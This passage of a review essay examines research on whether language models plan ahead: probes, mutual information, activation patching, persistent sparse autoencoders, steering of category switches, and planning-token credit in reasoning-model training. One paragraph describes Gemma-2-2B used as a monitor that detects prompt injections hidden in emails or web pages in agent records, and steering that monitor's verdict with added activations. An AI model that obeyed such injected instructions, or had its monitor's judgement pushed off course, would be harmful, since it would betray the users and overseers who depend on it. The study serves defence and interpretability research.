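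4. A second autoencoder does the same, with 64 codes, for the last-layer state at each position where the model writes a token.

The compression is drastic. In one of the experiments, a prefix had about 591,000 numbers on average, and its code can carry at most eight bits. The researchers then counted how often each prefix code $a$ occurred with each later code $b$ and computed the mutual information,

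$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between the prefix code and the later code is zero if knowing the prefix code doesn't help predict the later one. It would be one bit if there were only two later codes, equally common, and the prefix code always determined which one occurred.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each value by the largest in the same comparison, so the result shows how information changes with distance but not the total amount. The codes ranked the cases correctly on artificial data with known mutual information.

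The researchers argue that measuring mutual information is safer than comparing probe scores, because a probe can predict a constant target perfectly even though the hidden state contains no information about it. But the prefix states contain the prefix text, so any regularity connecting earlier text with later text can raise the mutual information, even if the model has done nothing to prepare for the later text. The researchers say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

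### Sentences built from nested units

A synthetic grammar is a good place to look for a hierarchy because its units are nested and the experimenter knows where each one ends. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues based their grammar on work by Allen-Zhu, which they cite as evidence that probes can reveal the algorithms language models use.

Each sentence starts as a single symbol. A program replaces it with two or three symbols from the next level down, replaces each of those in the same way, and after four rounds has a string of ordinary tokens. It chooses each replacement at random from a set of three to five alternatives. The smallest units therefore span 2 or 3 tokens, units one level up span 4 to 9, and units two levels up span 8 to 27.

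The mutual information between the prefix code and the model's output was highest for the first token and had dropped to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. A model with more than twice as many parameters showed the same rapid decline, and the researchers conclude that these models plan over a short horizon.

Some of that decline must come from the grammar. The program chooses every replacement at random, so much of what comes ten tokens later has not been determined when the prefix ends, and no model could have stored it. The average also hides any sudden drops. If a model held one state until the end of a nine-token unit and then changed it, the average would still fall smoothly, because the prefixes stop at random points and some would have eight tokens of the unit left while others had only one.

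A direct test for nested units would use a probe to read each unit's parent symbol from the hidden states, both inside the unit and at its last token, and check whether that information stops influencing the model once the unit is complete. The test would also need to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the last few tokens, since a short string may be enough to identify the symbol that produced it. The horizon experiment didn't include this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the models' states follow the grammar's units.

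### Finding a path through a graph

The same method gave a very different result when the later tokens followed from the prompt. Each prompt listed the connections in a small graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. The other nodes had random numbers, so the model couldn't memorise routes.

For paths with two intermediate nodes, the prefix code contained more information about the second node than about the first. For paths with four, the amount of information stayed relatively high along the whole path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal. How far ahead a model's hidden states encode the text therefore seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the model.

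The researchers also tested whether the models kept track of a correct route they didn't take. Every graph had two correct routes and at least one decoy of the same length that started at node 1 but never reached the goal. These routes shared no intermediate nodes. They compared how much information the prefix code contained about the unused correct route and about a decoy, using only graphs the model solved.

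| Path length | Training | Information about the unused route, relative to the decoy | Paths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes in between | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Two nodes in between | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Four nodes in between | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Four nodes in between | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

To train the model to predict several tokens, the researchers gave it extra outputs that predicted tokens further ahead. These outputs helped on the longer paths but not on the shorter ones, and the researchers found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

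The decoy is a good control because the prompt lists its connections too. If the states simply stored the prompt, they should contain about as much information about the decoy as about the unused route. They contain less about the decoy, so the models seem to have picked out the nodes that lead to the goal. This is a little like Claude having both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. But the researchers didn't alter the states to see whether a model would switch to the other route, so it isn't clear that the information about the unused route has any effect.

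The 60% success rate on longer paths is also weak evidence of looking ahead, because two of the three main routes from the start are correct. A model that picked a route at random and followed it without mistakes would succeed two-thirds of the time. The shorter task provides better evidence. It has two correct routes and two decoys, so random choice would succeed 50% of the time, and the model trained on next tokens solved 92%.

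Ustaomeroglu and colleagues examined which parts of the earlier computation on natural text are informative about the next few tokens. They divided the preceding text into blocks of 16 tokens. The most recent block and the last layers were the most informative, and most of that block's information came from its final token. Earlier blocks also contributed some information. These results describe how far back the model draws information from, but there is still no comparable measurement on natural text of how far ahead its hidden states contain information about the coming text.

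### From the next paragraph to a whole answer

A paragraph break is a natural place to look for a longer plan, because a writer has just finished one topic and may be about to choose another. Hanna and Ameisen describe ParaScopes (Pochinkov, 2025), which tries to decode a new paragraph's topic from the model's residual stream just before the paragraph begins. The method is much like the transplants in *Future Lens*. However, the previous paragraphs may already make the next topic obvious, so decoding it may not reveal a plan.

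Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, went further and looked for properties of a whole answer before the model had written any of it. They ran each prompt through a model, saved the hidden states and let the model answer, always taking its most probable token. Then they trained a small nonlinear probe to predict six properties of the answer from the saved states:

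- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option that it would choose in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would be correct

The experiments covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks. Their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the true values, more strongly in the tuned models. The probes still worked on a different dataset for the same task, though less accurately. Within each model family, they did better on larger models.

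The probes also predicted answer length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true length, even when the models had seen examples, and tuned models did only slightly better. The hidden states evidently contain information about length in a form that the models can't easily report.

Some of these properties are unlikely to be planned. A model presumably doesn't plan to get a question wrong, so a probe that predicts errors more likely detects that the question is hard or unfamiliar. In the two tasks about content, the predicted text is also shorter than "a whole answer" suggests. For tuned models, the story prompt asks for a single sentence with a new animal, and the multiple-choice prompt asks for one short sentence before the answer.

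Dong and his co-authors also tested how well probes could predict the animal choice and answer correctness as the model wrote its answer. The probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as an initial outline, then more local writing, then a clearer plan as context builds up. But they used probes trained on states from the end of the prompt. The model may represent the same information differently halfway through a sentence, and the probes would then fail even though the information was still there. The rise near the end could also occur because the words just before the animal make it easier to guess.

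### What a probe has to add to the prompt

Random guessing is too low a bar for results like these. The model computes its hidden state from the prompt, so the state can't contain more information about the answer than the prompt does. If $x$ is the prompt, $h$ the state and $g$ a property of the answer,

$$I(h;g) \le I(x;g)$$

When the model always picks its most probable token, the prompt fully determines the answer, so in principle anyone with enough computing power could predict all six properties from the prompt alone by running the model. The important issue is how much of this computation, beyond understanding the question, the model has already done by the end of the prompt.

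Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the animal task has 400 stories and the model introduces a fox, a duck, a cat and a dog in 100 each, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The stories are set equally often in a forest, by a pond, in a kitchen and on a street. In the 100 forest stories, the model picks the fox 55 times and each of the other animals 15 times. It favours the duck by the pond, the cat in the kitchen and the dog on the street by the same margin.

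A classifier given only the setting can be right in 220 of the 400 stories, or 55%, by always picking the most common animal for that setting. If a probe on the hidden state is right in 260, or 65%, it beats chance by 40 percentage points but beats the setting-only classifier by only 10. Even those 10 points might come from other details in the story, such as a child who wants a pet.

A fair baseline is therefore a classifier of similar power that is given only the words of the prompt. Another useful comparison would be the same model's state after it has processed the story's first sentence but not the instruction to add an animal. Nothing has prompted the model to choose an animal at that point, so anything a probe can predict comes from the story itself. Only the improvement over these baselines could be evidence that the model has chosen an animal.

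Similar baselines would help with the other properties. A question such as "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one. The probes' transfer between datasets doesn't settle whether they detect more than these differences between questions, because the difficulty of a problem would transfer too.

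Random sampling, which chatbots commonly use, further limits what the state can contain. If the same prompt leads to a fox half the time and an owl the other half, the state at the end of the prompt is identical in both cases, so it can contain the odds of each animal but not which one will appear. Dong and colleagues suggest training probes to predict such odds, which would at least distinguish a model that strongly favours one animal from one that gives several animals similar odds.

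### Swapping the state at the end of the prompt

The best evidence against interpreting these results as planning comes from an experiment in an appendix by Hanna and Ameisen. They repeated the animal task on Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues used, and on the Qwen-3 family. They gave the models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and kept the cases with the four most common animals, which typically left at least 600.

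The decoding result held up for Llama. Its probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, in every layer except the first. Qwen-3's 8B and 32B models scored about 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first story, they replaced its activations at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from the second prompt. If the choice of animal was fixed by that token and stored in its activations, the model should have written the second story's animal.

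It did so less than 10% of the time in every patched model. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases. The patch had more effect on Llama than on the other models, but it still usually failed, even though it replaced all the information that the probe had used.

The models may still have already selected an animal. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that other representations may also influence which animal appears, and the models can still attend to the rest of the original prompt. A stronger test would replace the states at every position after the story's first sentence, where the instruction to add an animal appears.

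They also point out that the wording of the sentences depends little on which animal appears. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but a cat or a squirrel could just as well be small and curious. The model could have written most of that sentence before choosing the fox. So even if a stronger patch did change the animal, the example would give little evidence of backward planning.

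These experiments support only the first of the five tests with much confidence, and that support is weaker for whole answers because baselines are missing. The transplants in *Future Lens* show that a state can influence a few tokens, with help from the words in between, but there is no comparable causal result for longer spans. Probes and mutual information could still help test for persistence and endings if researchers tracked the same state through a text and checked whether it changed when a unit was complete. To test recombination, researchers would need to take a state that directs one paragraph or step and use it in a new sequence, which none of these experiments did.

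## Features that persist and signals that a topic is about to change

To work like a manager, a state has to persist while the model writes many tokens and then be replaced by another. A probe trained at a single position can't show persistence or replacement. Researchers have looked for persistent states among sparse features that change slowly, and for signs that a state is ending in the activations just before a model changes the subject.

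### Why ordinary sparse features hide duration

An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes one residual-stream vector at a time, without access to which features were active at the previous token. If a "cosmology" feature is active at one token and inactive for the next three, the training loss doesn't penalize the gap. Each vector does contain context from earlier tokens, but because only about 20 of 16,384 features are active per vector in the experiments below, those features tend to represent the current word.

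Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first checked whether ordinary features persist anyway. Each feature $j$ has a direction in the residual stream, and $p_j^{(t)}$ measures how far the vector at token $t$ points that way. When the feature is active, $p_j$ is above its average. They calculated how much of that excess is left $\tau$ tokens later:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{E[\,p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t\,] - E[\,p_j\,]}{E[\,p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t\,] - E[\,p_j\,]}$$

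A value of 1 means that all of the excess remains, and 0 means that the vector is back to average. In two small open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the excess fell roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about 0.32 in ordinary documents and 0.9 in a shuffled control made of sentences from different documents. At those rates, about 23% of the excess present one token after the feature activated would remain after 100 tokens of an ordinary document, and under 2% would remain in the shuffled text.

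The hidden states therefore contain long-lasting signals, and this measurement doesn't depend on any method designed to find slow features. But the control suggests that each vector largely reflects the surrounding text, because the signals last while the document stays on its subject and fade quickly when it doesn't.

### Giving features a memory

Bhalla and colleagues built persistence into the training objective in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). According to Luo and colleagues, the method reserves a group of features for high-level information before training starts. A contrastive objective then pushes these features towards similar activations at nearby tokens, in addition to the usual objective of reconstructing each vector. Smoothness in the reserved features is therefore weak evidence about the language model. When Luo and colleagues trained their own version with 20% of the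 features reserved, the reserved features did not clearly outlast the others on the $R_j$ measure.

Luo and colleagues wanted each feature to find its own timescale. Their encoder produces sparse activations $a_j^{(t)}$ at each token as before, but the decoder reads a running average of them:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

The coefficient $\lambda_j$, which training can set anywhere between 0 and 0.999, determines how much of a feature's old value carries over at each step. At 0, the feature behaves like an ordinary one. The objective is still to reconstruct each vector, so a feature gets a high $\lambda_j$ only if its past value helps to describe later vectors.

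Most features were fast. In Pythia-160M the median $\lambda_j$ was about 0.13, and only about one feature in twenty exceeded 0.45. The distribution barely changed with different initial values of $\lambda_j$ or with sequence lengths from 32 to 512 tokens. Larger models had slower features, with a median of 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

Luo and colleagues call the highest 1% of features (164 of them) "slow". Their examples from Gemma include a feature for cosmology, with $\lambda = 0.918$, and one for ethnic conflict, with $\lambda = 0.824$. The fast features include one for the word "In" at the start of a sentence and one for the phrase "all of". Fast features activate unusually often at nouns, and slow ones at punctuation and conjunctions. The pattern for slow features fits the rhyme experiments, in which some models stored information about the next line at a line break.

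Even the slow features fade quickly without new activation. A feature's state halves after $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$ tokens, which is about eight tokens for the cosmology feature, the slowest example in the paper, and two for the slowest Pythia example. After 50 tokens, the cosmology feature would have about 1% of its value left if it didn't activate again. To last for a paragraph, it has to keep activating, which it will do if the paragraph keeps mentioning cosmology.

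### Subjects in exam questions

To see what the slow features represent, the researchers used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They took 100 sequences from five subjects, including abstract algebra, astronomy and European history, and plotted the slow features' states at the last 20 tokens of each sequence. In both models the points clustered by subject, even though the autoencoder was trained without subject labels. With ordinary sparse features, the subjects were mixed together.

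Such plots can exaggerate how cleanly groups separate, so a second test is more useful. Luo and colleagues joined passages on different subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the subject of each token. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random token from a given subject above a random token from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

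The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, including versions in which the researchers added averaging to an ordinary autoencoder after training it. The last column gives the share of variation in the model's vectors that each version reconstructs.

| What the probe reads | AUC, 1% of features | AUC, all features | Variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 0.52 (random 1%) | 0.79 | 73% |
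| Ordinary features, averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.64 (random 1%) | 0.91 | 25% |
| Ordinary features, each with its own $\lambda$ fitted afterwards | 0.55 (slowest 1%) | 0.81 | 73% |
| Persistent autoencoder | 0.80 (slowest 1%) | 0.83 | 73% |

The persistent autoencoder's 164 slowest features do far better than the alternatives and nearly as well as its full set. Fitting timescales after the features were learned didn't achieve this, so it matters that the two were learned together.

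### How much of the persistence comes from the method

The second row of the table weakens the claim that slow features reveal something special. Plain averaging with one fixed coefficient raised the AUC for all features from 0.79 to 0.91, higher than the persistent autoencoder reached, although it ruined the reconstruction. A running average of almost anything related to the words will make the subject easier to identify, because ten words from an algebra question identify the subject better than one does.

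Other measurements in the paper also indicate that the smooth, subject-like states are largely a product of the running average. Before averaging, the slow features in Gemma changed more from token to token than ordinary features did. In a sequence made of one sentence from each of four subjects, the slow features' raw activations were barely more similar within a subject than across subjects, with mean similarities of 0.17 and 0.14. Averaging widened this gap from 0.03 to 0.57.

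The evidence for the timescales themselves is stronger. The loss doesn't reward a high $\lambda_j$, and when the researchers made all the features share one coefficient, it fell to about 0.04. Features with a higher $\lambda_j$ also had a higher $R_j$, which is computed from the model's own vectors without any averaging. So the method doesn't force features to be slow, and its ranking of them reflects a real difference in the hidden states.

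It is unclear how much the language model contributes beyond the text it reads. Luo and colleagues don't report training a persistent autoencoder on the shuffled documents or on the activations of an untrained network. If the slow features survived on shuffled text, the method would be finding persistence in text that has no persistent topic. An untrained network would be a more demanding control because its activations still depend on which words are present. If it gave a similar set of slow features, that would show that ordinary documents and a running average are enough to produce them. Only what the trained model adds beyond that could count as a state it has learned to maintain.

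Their causal test doesn't resolve this. They took records of an AI agent at work, some containing a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page), and ran Gemma-2-2B on them as a monitor. A probe on the slow features could still detect the injection up to 350 tokens later, when accuracy with the fast features had fallen towards chance. They then added a direction built from the slow features to the monitor's activations and asked it whether an injection had occurred. This shifted its answer towards "yes" more than directions built from the other features did.

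But Luo and colleagues added the direction at the last token of the question, so its effect doesn't depend on any state having lasted 350 tokens. Adding it also changed only a yes-or-no judgement about text someone else had written. They acknowledge that they haven't shown any effect on the agent's actions.

### When the model changes the subject itself

In the spliced exam questions, the researchers chose where each subject ended. A better place to look for termination is a task in which the model's own output determines when the topic changes. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) used such a task from psychology in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*. They asked five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many different animals as they could. Like people, the models list clusters of related animals, such as several farm animals in a row,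 and then switch to another kind.

The researchers sorted the animals into standard categories, which can overlap, since an alligator is both a reptile and a water animal. They counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. The clusters were short, averaging 2.2 to 3.2 animals depending on the model.

Psychologists compare this behaviour to foraging, where an animal eats from one bush until the berries run low and then looks for another. To test the comparison, Leckie and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which scores words by how much a vector from a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce them. They counted how many of the 25 top-scoring words were animals from the current category that the model had not yet used. The models became more likely to switch categories as this number fell.

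Running out of animals in general might explain that, so they also counted the category members the model had not yet named. In Gemma-2-9B, the supply among the top 25 words clearly predicted better than this count through most of the network. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted better only in the last fifth of the layers, close to where the model picks its next word. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was not statistically significant.

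Words for the next category also became more active shortly before a switch. For example, "water" tends to become more active before the model moves on to sea animals. Labels for other categories rose too, then dropped after the switch. Leckie and colleagues suggest that categories compete and one wins. However, most of the difference between the next category and the others appeared only at the switch, and in Qwen the next category's label was less active than the others just before the switch.

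### Forecasting a switch

A category label indicates what comes next in the list. Leckie and colleagues also looked for a general signal that the current cluster is about to end, regardless of what follows. They trained a classifier on the models' activations and tested it on categories it hadn't seen, which limits how much the classifier can rely on particular animals.

In Gemma-2-9B, the best AUC was 0.72 at the token just before a switch and 0.87 at the switch itself. Only the first figure measures prediction, and just one item ahead. At the switch, the new animal is already part of the text, so the classifier only has to detect that "shark" doesn't belong with "horse" and "cow".

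An AUC of 0.72 is also hard to judge. The models sampled their words at random from the predicted probabilities, so chance limits how well any classifier can forecast a switch. If the probability of a switch were 30% before every item, even a perfect reading of the activations would give an AUC of 0.5. The fairest comparison would be with the probability that the model's output assigns to animals outside the current category. If the classifier does no better than that, it has found an early version of the next-word prediction, and we need not assume a separate decision to end the cluster.

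In all five models, the signal grew stronger with each animal as a cluster approached its end, which does look like termination. This signal comes from the language model's own activations. The switching gate in Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller does a similar job, but they built the gate and trained it separately.

### Making a model switch or stay

Leckie and colleagues then added this signal to the activations while the models wrote their lists. At layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B, adding the signal raised the share of items that were switches from 29% to 70%, while a random change of the same size left it at 29%. Subtracting the signal cut the share to 7%. This is good evidence that the signal affects when the model switches.

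The effect depended heavily on the layer and the model. Subtracting the corresponding signal at layer 20 of the same model raised the switch rate to 62%, when it should have lowered it. In Llama-3.1-8B, random changes alone nearly doubled the rate at some layers. The changes were large (in every model but Qwen, the added vector was about half as long as a typical residual-stream vector), so some of these effects may come from disrupting the model.

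Even the successful suppression has a side effect. In a sample list from Gemma, the model names several farm animals and pets, then repeats the cow, pig and goat several times. It stays in the category partly by ignoring the instruction to name different animals. A longer-running option would continue its task, whereas this model seems to have lost track of which animals it had already named.

The researchers also steered the models towards a chosen category. In Gemma-2-9B, a vector made from the category's animals made the model switch to that category up to 68% of the time. It worked best in layer 40 of 42, where it probably raised the probability of those animals' names almost directly. A vector for a single label such as "water" worked up to 45% of the time, in layer 32. The second result is more interesting because the model had to turn a general label into a particular animal.

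But the researchers scored only the first animal after the intervention. They don't report whether the model then stayed with sea animals for the length of a normal cluster, so the experiment doesn't test persistence. Even if the model did stay, the first new animal might be the reason. A model that chose each animal only for its similarity to the last would also produce clusters, and steering it to "shark" once would be enough to start a run of sea animals. Leckie and colleagues say it is still unclear how far their results extend beyond listing, for instance to a model that changes strategy while solving a problem.

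### A network with timescales built in

Clusters of about three animals form only one level above the single item. In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) trained a network that represents several levels at once. Their toy language has nine "letters". Three letters make a word, three words make a sentence, and so on for four levels, giving sequences of 81 letters. The network had to classify nine such sequences.

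In the first layer, activity changed with nearly every symbol. In deeper layers it stayed stable for long stretches, and the changes seemed to line up with the ends of words and sentences. To measure how much context each layer used, the researchers cut the input into pieces, shuffled them and checked how much the layer's response changed. Shuffling whole sentences, for example, doesn't affect a layer that only needs single words. By this measure, the context grew from about one symbol in the first layer to more than 100 in the fourth, enough to cover an entire sequence.

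The network was not given the boundaries, but its architecture supplies much of what a language model would have to learn. Every layer keeps a memory of each feature through 50 fixed filters, whose time constants range from 1 to 81 steps, the length of a sequence. A pooling operation then preserves whether a pattern has occurred but discards when, which helps keep the output steady. The network also has four layers, matching the four levels of the language.

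All the layers have the same filters, so Sarkar and Howard did not assign longer timescales to the deeper ones. But stacking the layers has some of that effect, since the second layer stores outputs that already summarise a stretch of the past. Repeating the shuffling test on an untrained copy would show how much the training added. Unlike a language model, the network was trained on labels for whole sequences. It recognises long units in its input but never has to choose one and carry it out.

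### A persistent topic and a persistent goal

The same distinction applies to the slow features. When a model reads a page about cosmology, its cosmology features stay active because the text keeps activating them. A model following a plan to explain cosmology might have the same features active, but in that case they would be determining which words it writes. Neither probes nor ordinary steering can distinguish the two cases. Steering fails because the words it produces will themselves keep the topic feature active.

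An experiment can distinguish them by making the state and the text disagree. Suppose a model has listed several sea animals. At the next comma, an experimenter replaces its activations with those from the same place in a list of farm animals, then stops intervening. The experimenter then inserts a fixed remark that suits either list, such as "and there are several more of these", and lets the model continue. If the state only reflects the text, attention will retrieve the earlier sea animals and the model will go back to listing them. If the state is a goal that the model maintains, the model should list farm animals. Because the inserted words are the same in both cases, the effect can't be carried forward by a word the model chose under the intervention.

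The reverse experiment, with farm animals in the text and the sea-animal state at the comma, is also needed. If the model returns to the kind of animal in the text in both cases, that would be evidence against a goal stored at that comma, though the model might store one elsewhere. Replacing the activations at the animal names as well wouldn't settle the question, because that is close to editing the list.

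A similar experiment could test the ending. Suppose the instruction is to name exactly three farm animals and then move on to birds. Just after the third animal, a topic state should be strongest, because the text is most strongly about farm animals there, while a goal should weaken. If the goal does weaken, copying the activations from the comma after the third animal to the comma after the second should make the model start on birds one animal early.

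## Strategy and execution in reasoning models

Solving a mathematics problem in writing involves deciding when to try another method or go back and check a result. These are larger decisions than those involved in listing animals. Reasoning models are language models that write out many steps before answering. Developers often train them first to predict the next token and then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Hanna and Ameisen suggested that this second stage may put more pressure on a model to plan. A division between strategy and execution might therefore be easier to find in reasoning models than in couplets, but it would not come from next-token prediction alone.

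### Finding strategy in the wording

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a division between strategy and execution in the words that models write. They sorted the tokens of a solution into planning and execution tokens. Planning tokens belong to phrases that direct the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach". All other tokens, including calculations, substitutions and formatting, count as execution.

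To avoid labelling phrases by hand, they relied on the idea that strategic phrases recur across many problems, while the details of a calculation don't. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect every phrase of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions.
2. Convert each phrase into a vector with a network that places similar meanings close together, and group nearby phrases into clusters.
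3. Count how many solutions contain at least one phrase from each cluster.
4. Keep the top 20% of clusters by this count.

The phrases in the remaining clusters are called strategic grams. Clustering matters because a model can express the same intention in many ways, and each wording may be rare by itself.

Wang and his co-authors expect strategic phrases to be common across solutions but rare within any one solution. Their procedure checks only that a phrase is common across solutions, so any such phrase can get through. The published list of planning tokens mixes strategic phrases, such as "let's backtrack" and "the key insight is", with ordinary connectives and some execution. The connectives include "so", "but", "now" and "since", which a search for phrases of three to five words could not have found. The list also includes "rewrite the equation", which describes a routine step.

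### Two phases of training

The researchers tracked these tokens in eight models during reinforcement learning, including some that also process images. Early in training, the models' perplexity on execution tokens, which measures how poorly they predict those tokens, often fell sharply and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a first phase in which the model learns to carry out routine steps reliably, since one arithmetic error can make the final answer wrong.

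In the second phase, the models used a wider variety of strategic phrases, and their answers became longer and more accurate. The variety of routine steps that followed a given strategic phrase stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that later gains come mainly from exploring new strategies and combining skills the model already has.

They measure the variety of strategies with what they call semantic entropy. If $f_g$ is the share of all strategic phrases that are phrase $g$, then

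$$H_{\text{semantic}} = -\sum_g f_g \log_2 f_g$$

Token entropy uses the same formula on the model's next-token probabilities, and researchers usually average it over every position in the text. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that 95 of every 100 tokens are execution tokens and the model has four strategic phrases.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
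|---|---|---|
| Entropy at each execution token | 0.5 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Entropy at each planning token | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Average token entropy | 0.58 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Shares of the four phrases | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 25% each |
| Semantic entropy | 1.36 bits | 2 bits |

Average token entropy falls by about two-thirds because most tokens are routine and the model now predicts them with high confidence. Its strategic phrases have become more varied over the same period, so Wang and colleagues warn that practitioners who track only the average may wrongly conclude that a model has stopped exploring.

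Semantic entropy doesn't necessarily measure exploration. Suppose the training set has four equally common types of problem, and the model always uses a single strategic phrase for each type, with a different phrase for each. Its semantic entropy is 2 bits, even though it never tries a second approach to any problem. Measuring the variety of strategic phrases across repeated attempts at the same problem would be more informative.

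### Giving planning tokens more credit

GRPO, the method that internal RL closely follows, gives every token in an answer the same credit. Wang and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on tokens the model has already mastered. Their alternative, Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA), starts from the advantage $\hat{A}$, an answer's reward minus the average for the same problem. It then changes the advantage for planning tokens only:

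$$\hat{A}^{\text{HICRA}} = \begin{cases} \hat{A} + \alpha\,|\hat{A}| & \text{for planning tokens} \\ \hat{A} & \text{for execution tokens} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used in the experiments, planning tokens get 20% more credit in a successful answer and 20% less blame in a failed one.

HICRA scored higher than GRPO in 27 of 30 comparisons across five text-only models and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for four of the models, with GRPO's score first. AIME is a difficult American school competition.

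| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5 → 73.1 | 60.0 → 65.1 | 96.2 → 97.2 | 72.7 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 → 31.0 | 23.8 → 27.6 | 83.0 → 89.0 | 45.8 → 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3 → 18.8 | 11.4 → 14.8 | 77.6 → 80.2 | 41.9 → 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9 → 8.3 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 53.0 → 54.8 | 20.3 → 21.2 |

HICRA's gains over GRPO are fairly consistent in the Qwen models, but it compares less well with Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a training recipe that treats all tokens alike. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, HICRA beat ORZ on one benchmark, lost on another, and had the same score to one decimal place on the other four. Four such ties would be a surprising coincidence, so the table may contain a copying error. If the scores are right, HICRA had little advantage over a good recipe without a hierarchy.

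HICRA also encourages the listed phrases whether or not they help. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under GRPO, each token gets an advantage of 0.5 in a correct answer and −0.5 in a wrong one. HICRA changes these to 0.6 and −0.4 for planning tokens. A listed phrase that appears equally often in correct and wrong answers therefore averages 0 under GRPO but +0.1 under HICRA, so training pushes the model to use it more.

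That may be a useful way to get a model to explore, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that HICRA sustains higher semantic entropy than GRPO and connect this to its better accuracy. Semantic entropy is measured on the same phrases that HICRA encourages, so it could rise for that reason alone. They also compared HICRA with a method that encourages variety at every token, which made answers longer without consistently improving accuracy. A better control would give HICRA's bonus to equally common phrases unrelated to strategy.

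### What the phases can establish

The evidence for the phases is correlational. The variety of strategic phrases, the length of answers and accuracy all rise during training, but this doesn't show which causes which. For example, a model that learns to check its work will write longer answers with more kinds of strategic phrases, and the checking alone might explain its better accuracy.

The order of the phases is also less general than the summary suggests. In four of the eight models, the first phase was short or absent. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models already have the routine skills. This is plausible, but their theory then fits models both with and without a first phase. Llama-3.1-8B-Base consolidated its routine skills but then failed to diversify its strategies, and its performance stagnated and eventually got worse. At most three models therefore showed both phases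 clearly.

An analysis of errors gives some independent support. The researchers had GPT-4o choose the main reason for each failed answer, and planning errors fell more than other errors. However, GPT-4o may count an answer with both a bad plan and an arithmetic mistake only as a planning error. If training fixes the plan but not the arithmetic, the answer then counts as an arithmetic error. Recorded arithmetic errors can therefore stay level even while the model's arithmetic improves.

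Wang and colleagues tested the robustness of their results by randomly removing 30% of the strategic phrases and repeating the analysis on two models. The semantic entropy curves kept the same shape and the other curves changed only slightly, so the results don't depend on having a complete list. The test doesn't show that the phrases represent strategy, because a random 70% of the list has roughly the same mixture of strategic phrases and connectives as the full list. The researchers also note that semantic entropy isn't very sensitive to small changes in phrase frequency.

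Wang and colleagues say that human-written solutions in the pretraining data already have this hierarchical structure and that reinforcement learning rediscovers it. So even if the phrases recorded strategy perfectly, their results would show which parts of an inherited pattern improve during training, not that reinforcement learning invented the hierarchy. Unlike Kobayashi and colleagues, they didn't examine the models' activations.

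### A few influential tokens

Later papers have repeated the claim more often than they have tested it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, presents HICRA as significantly better than treating all tokens alike, but it summarises the original results rather than replicating them.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) provide more independent evidence in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*. They had a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, write solutions and compared its next-token predictions with those of a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The largest disagreements fell on a small share of tokens, mostly in the first fifth of the answer. Planning words, identified with a simple heuristic classifier, made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14% of the 1% with the largest disagreement, so they were about seven times overrepresented there but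 still a minority.

The researchers also found that the models disagree most where the base model is uncertain. Part of this follows from how they measured disagreement. They used cross-entropy, which is the sum of the base model's own uncertainty and its divergence from the reasoning model:

$$-\sum_y p_b(y)\log p_r(y) = H(p_b) + D_{KL}(p_b \,\|\, p_r)$$

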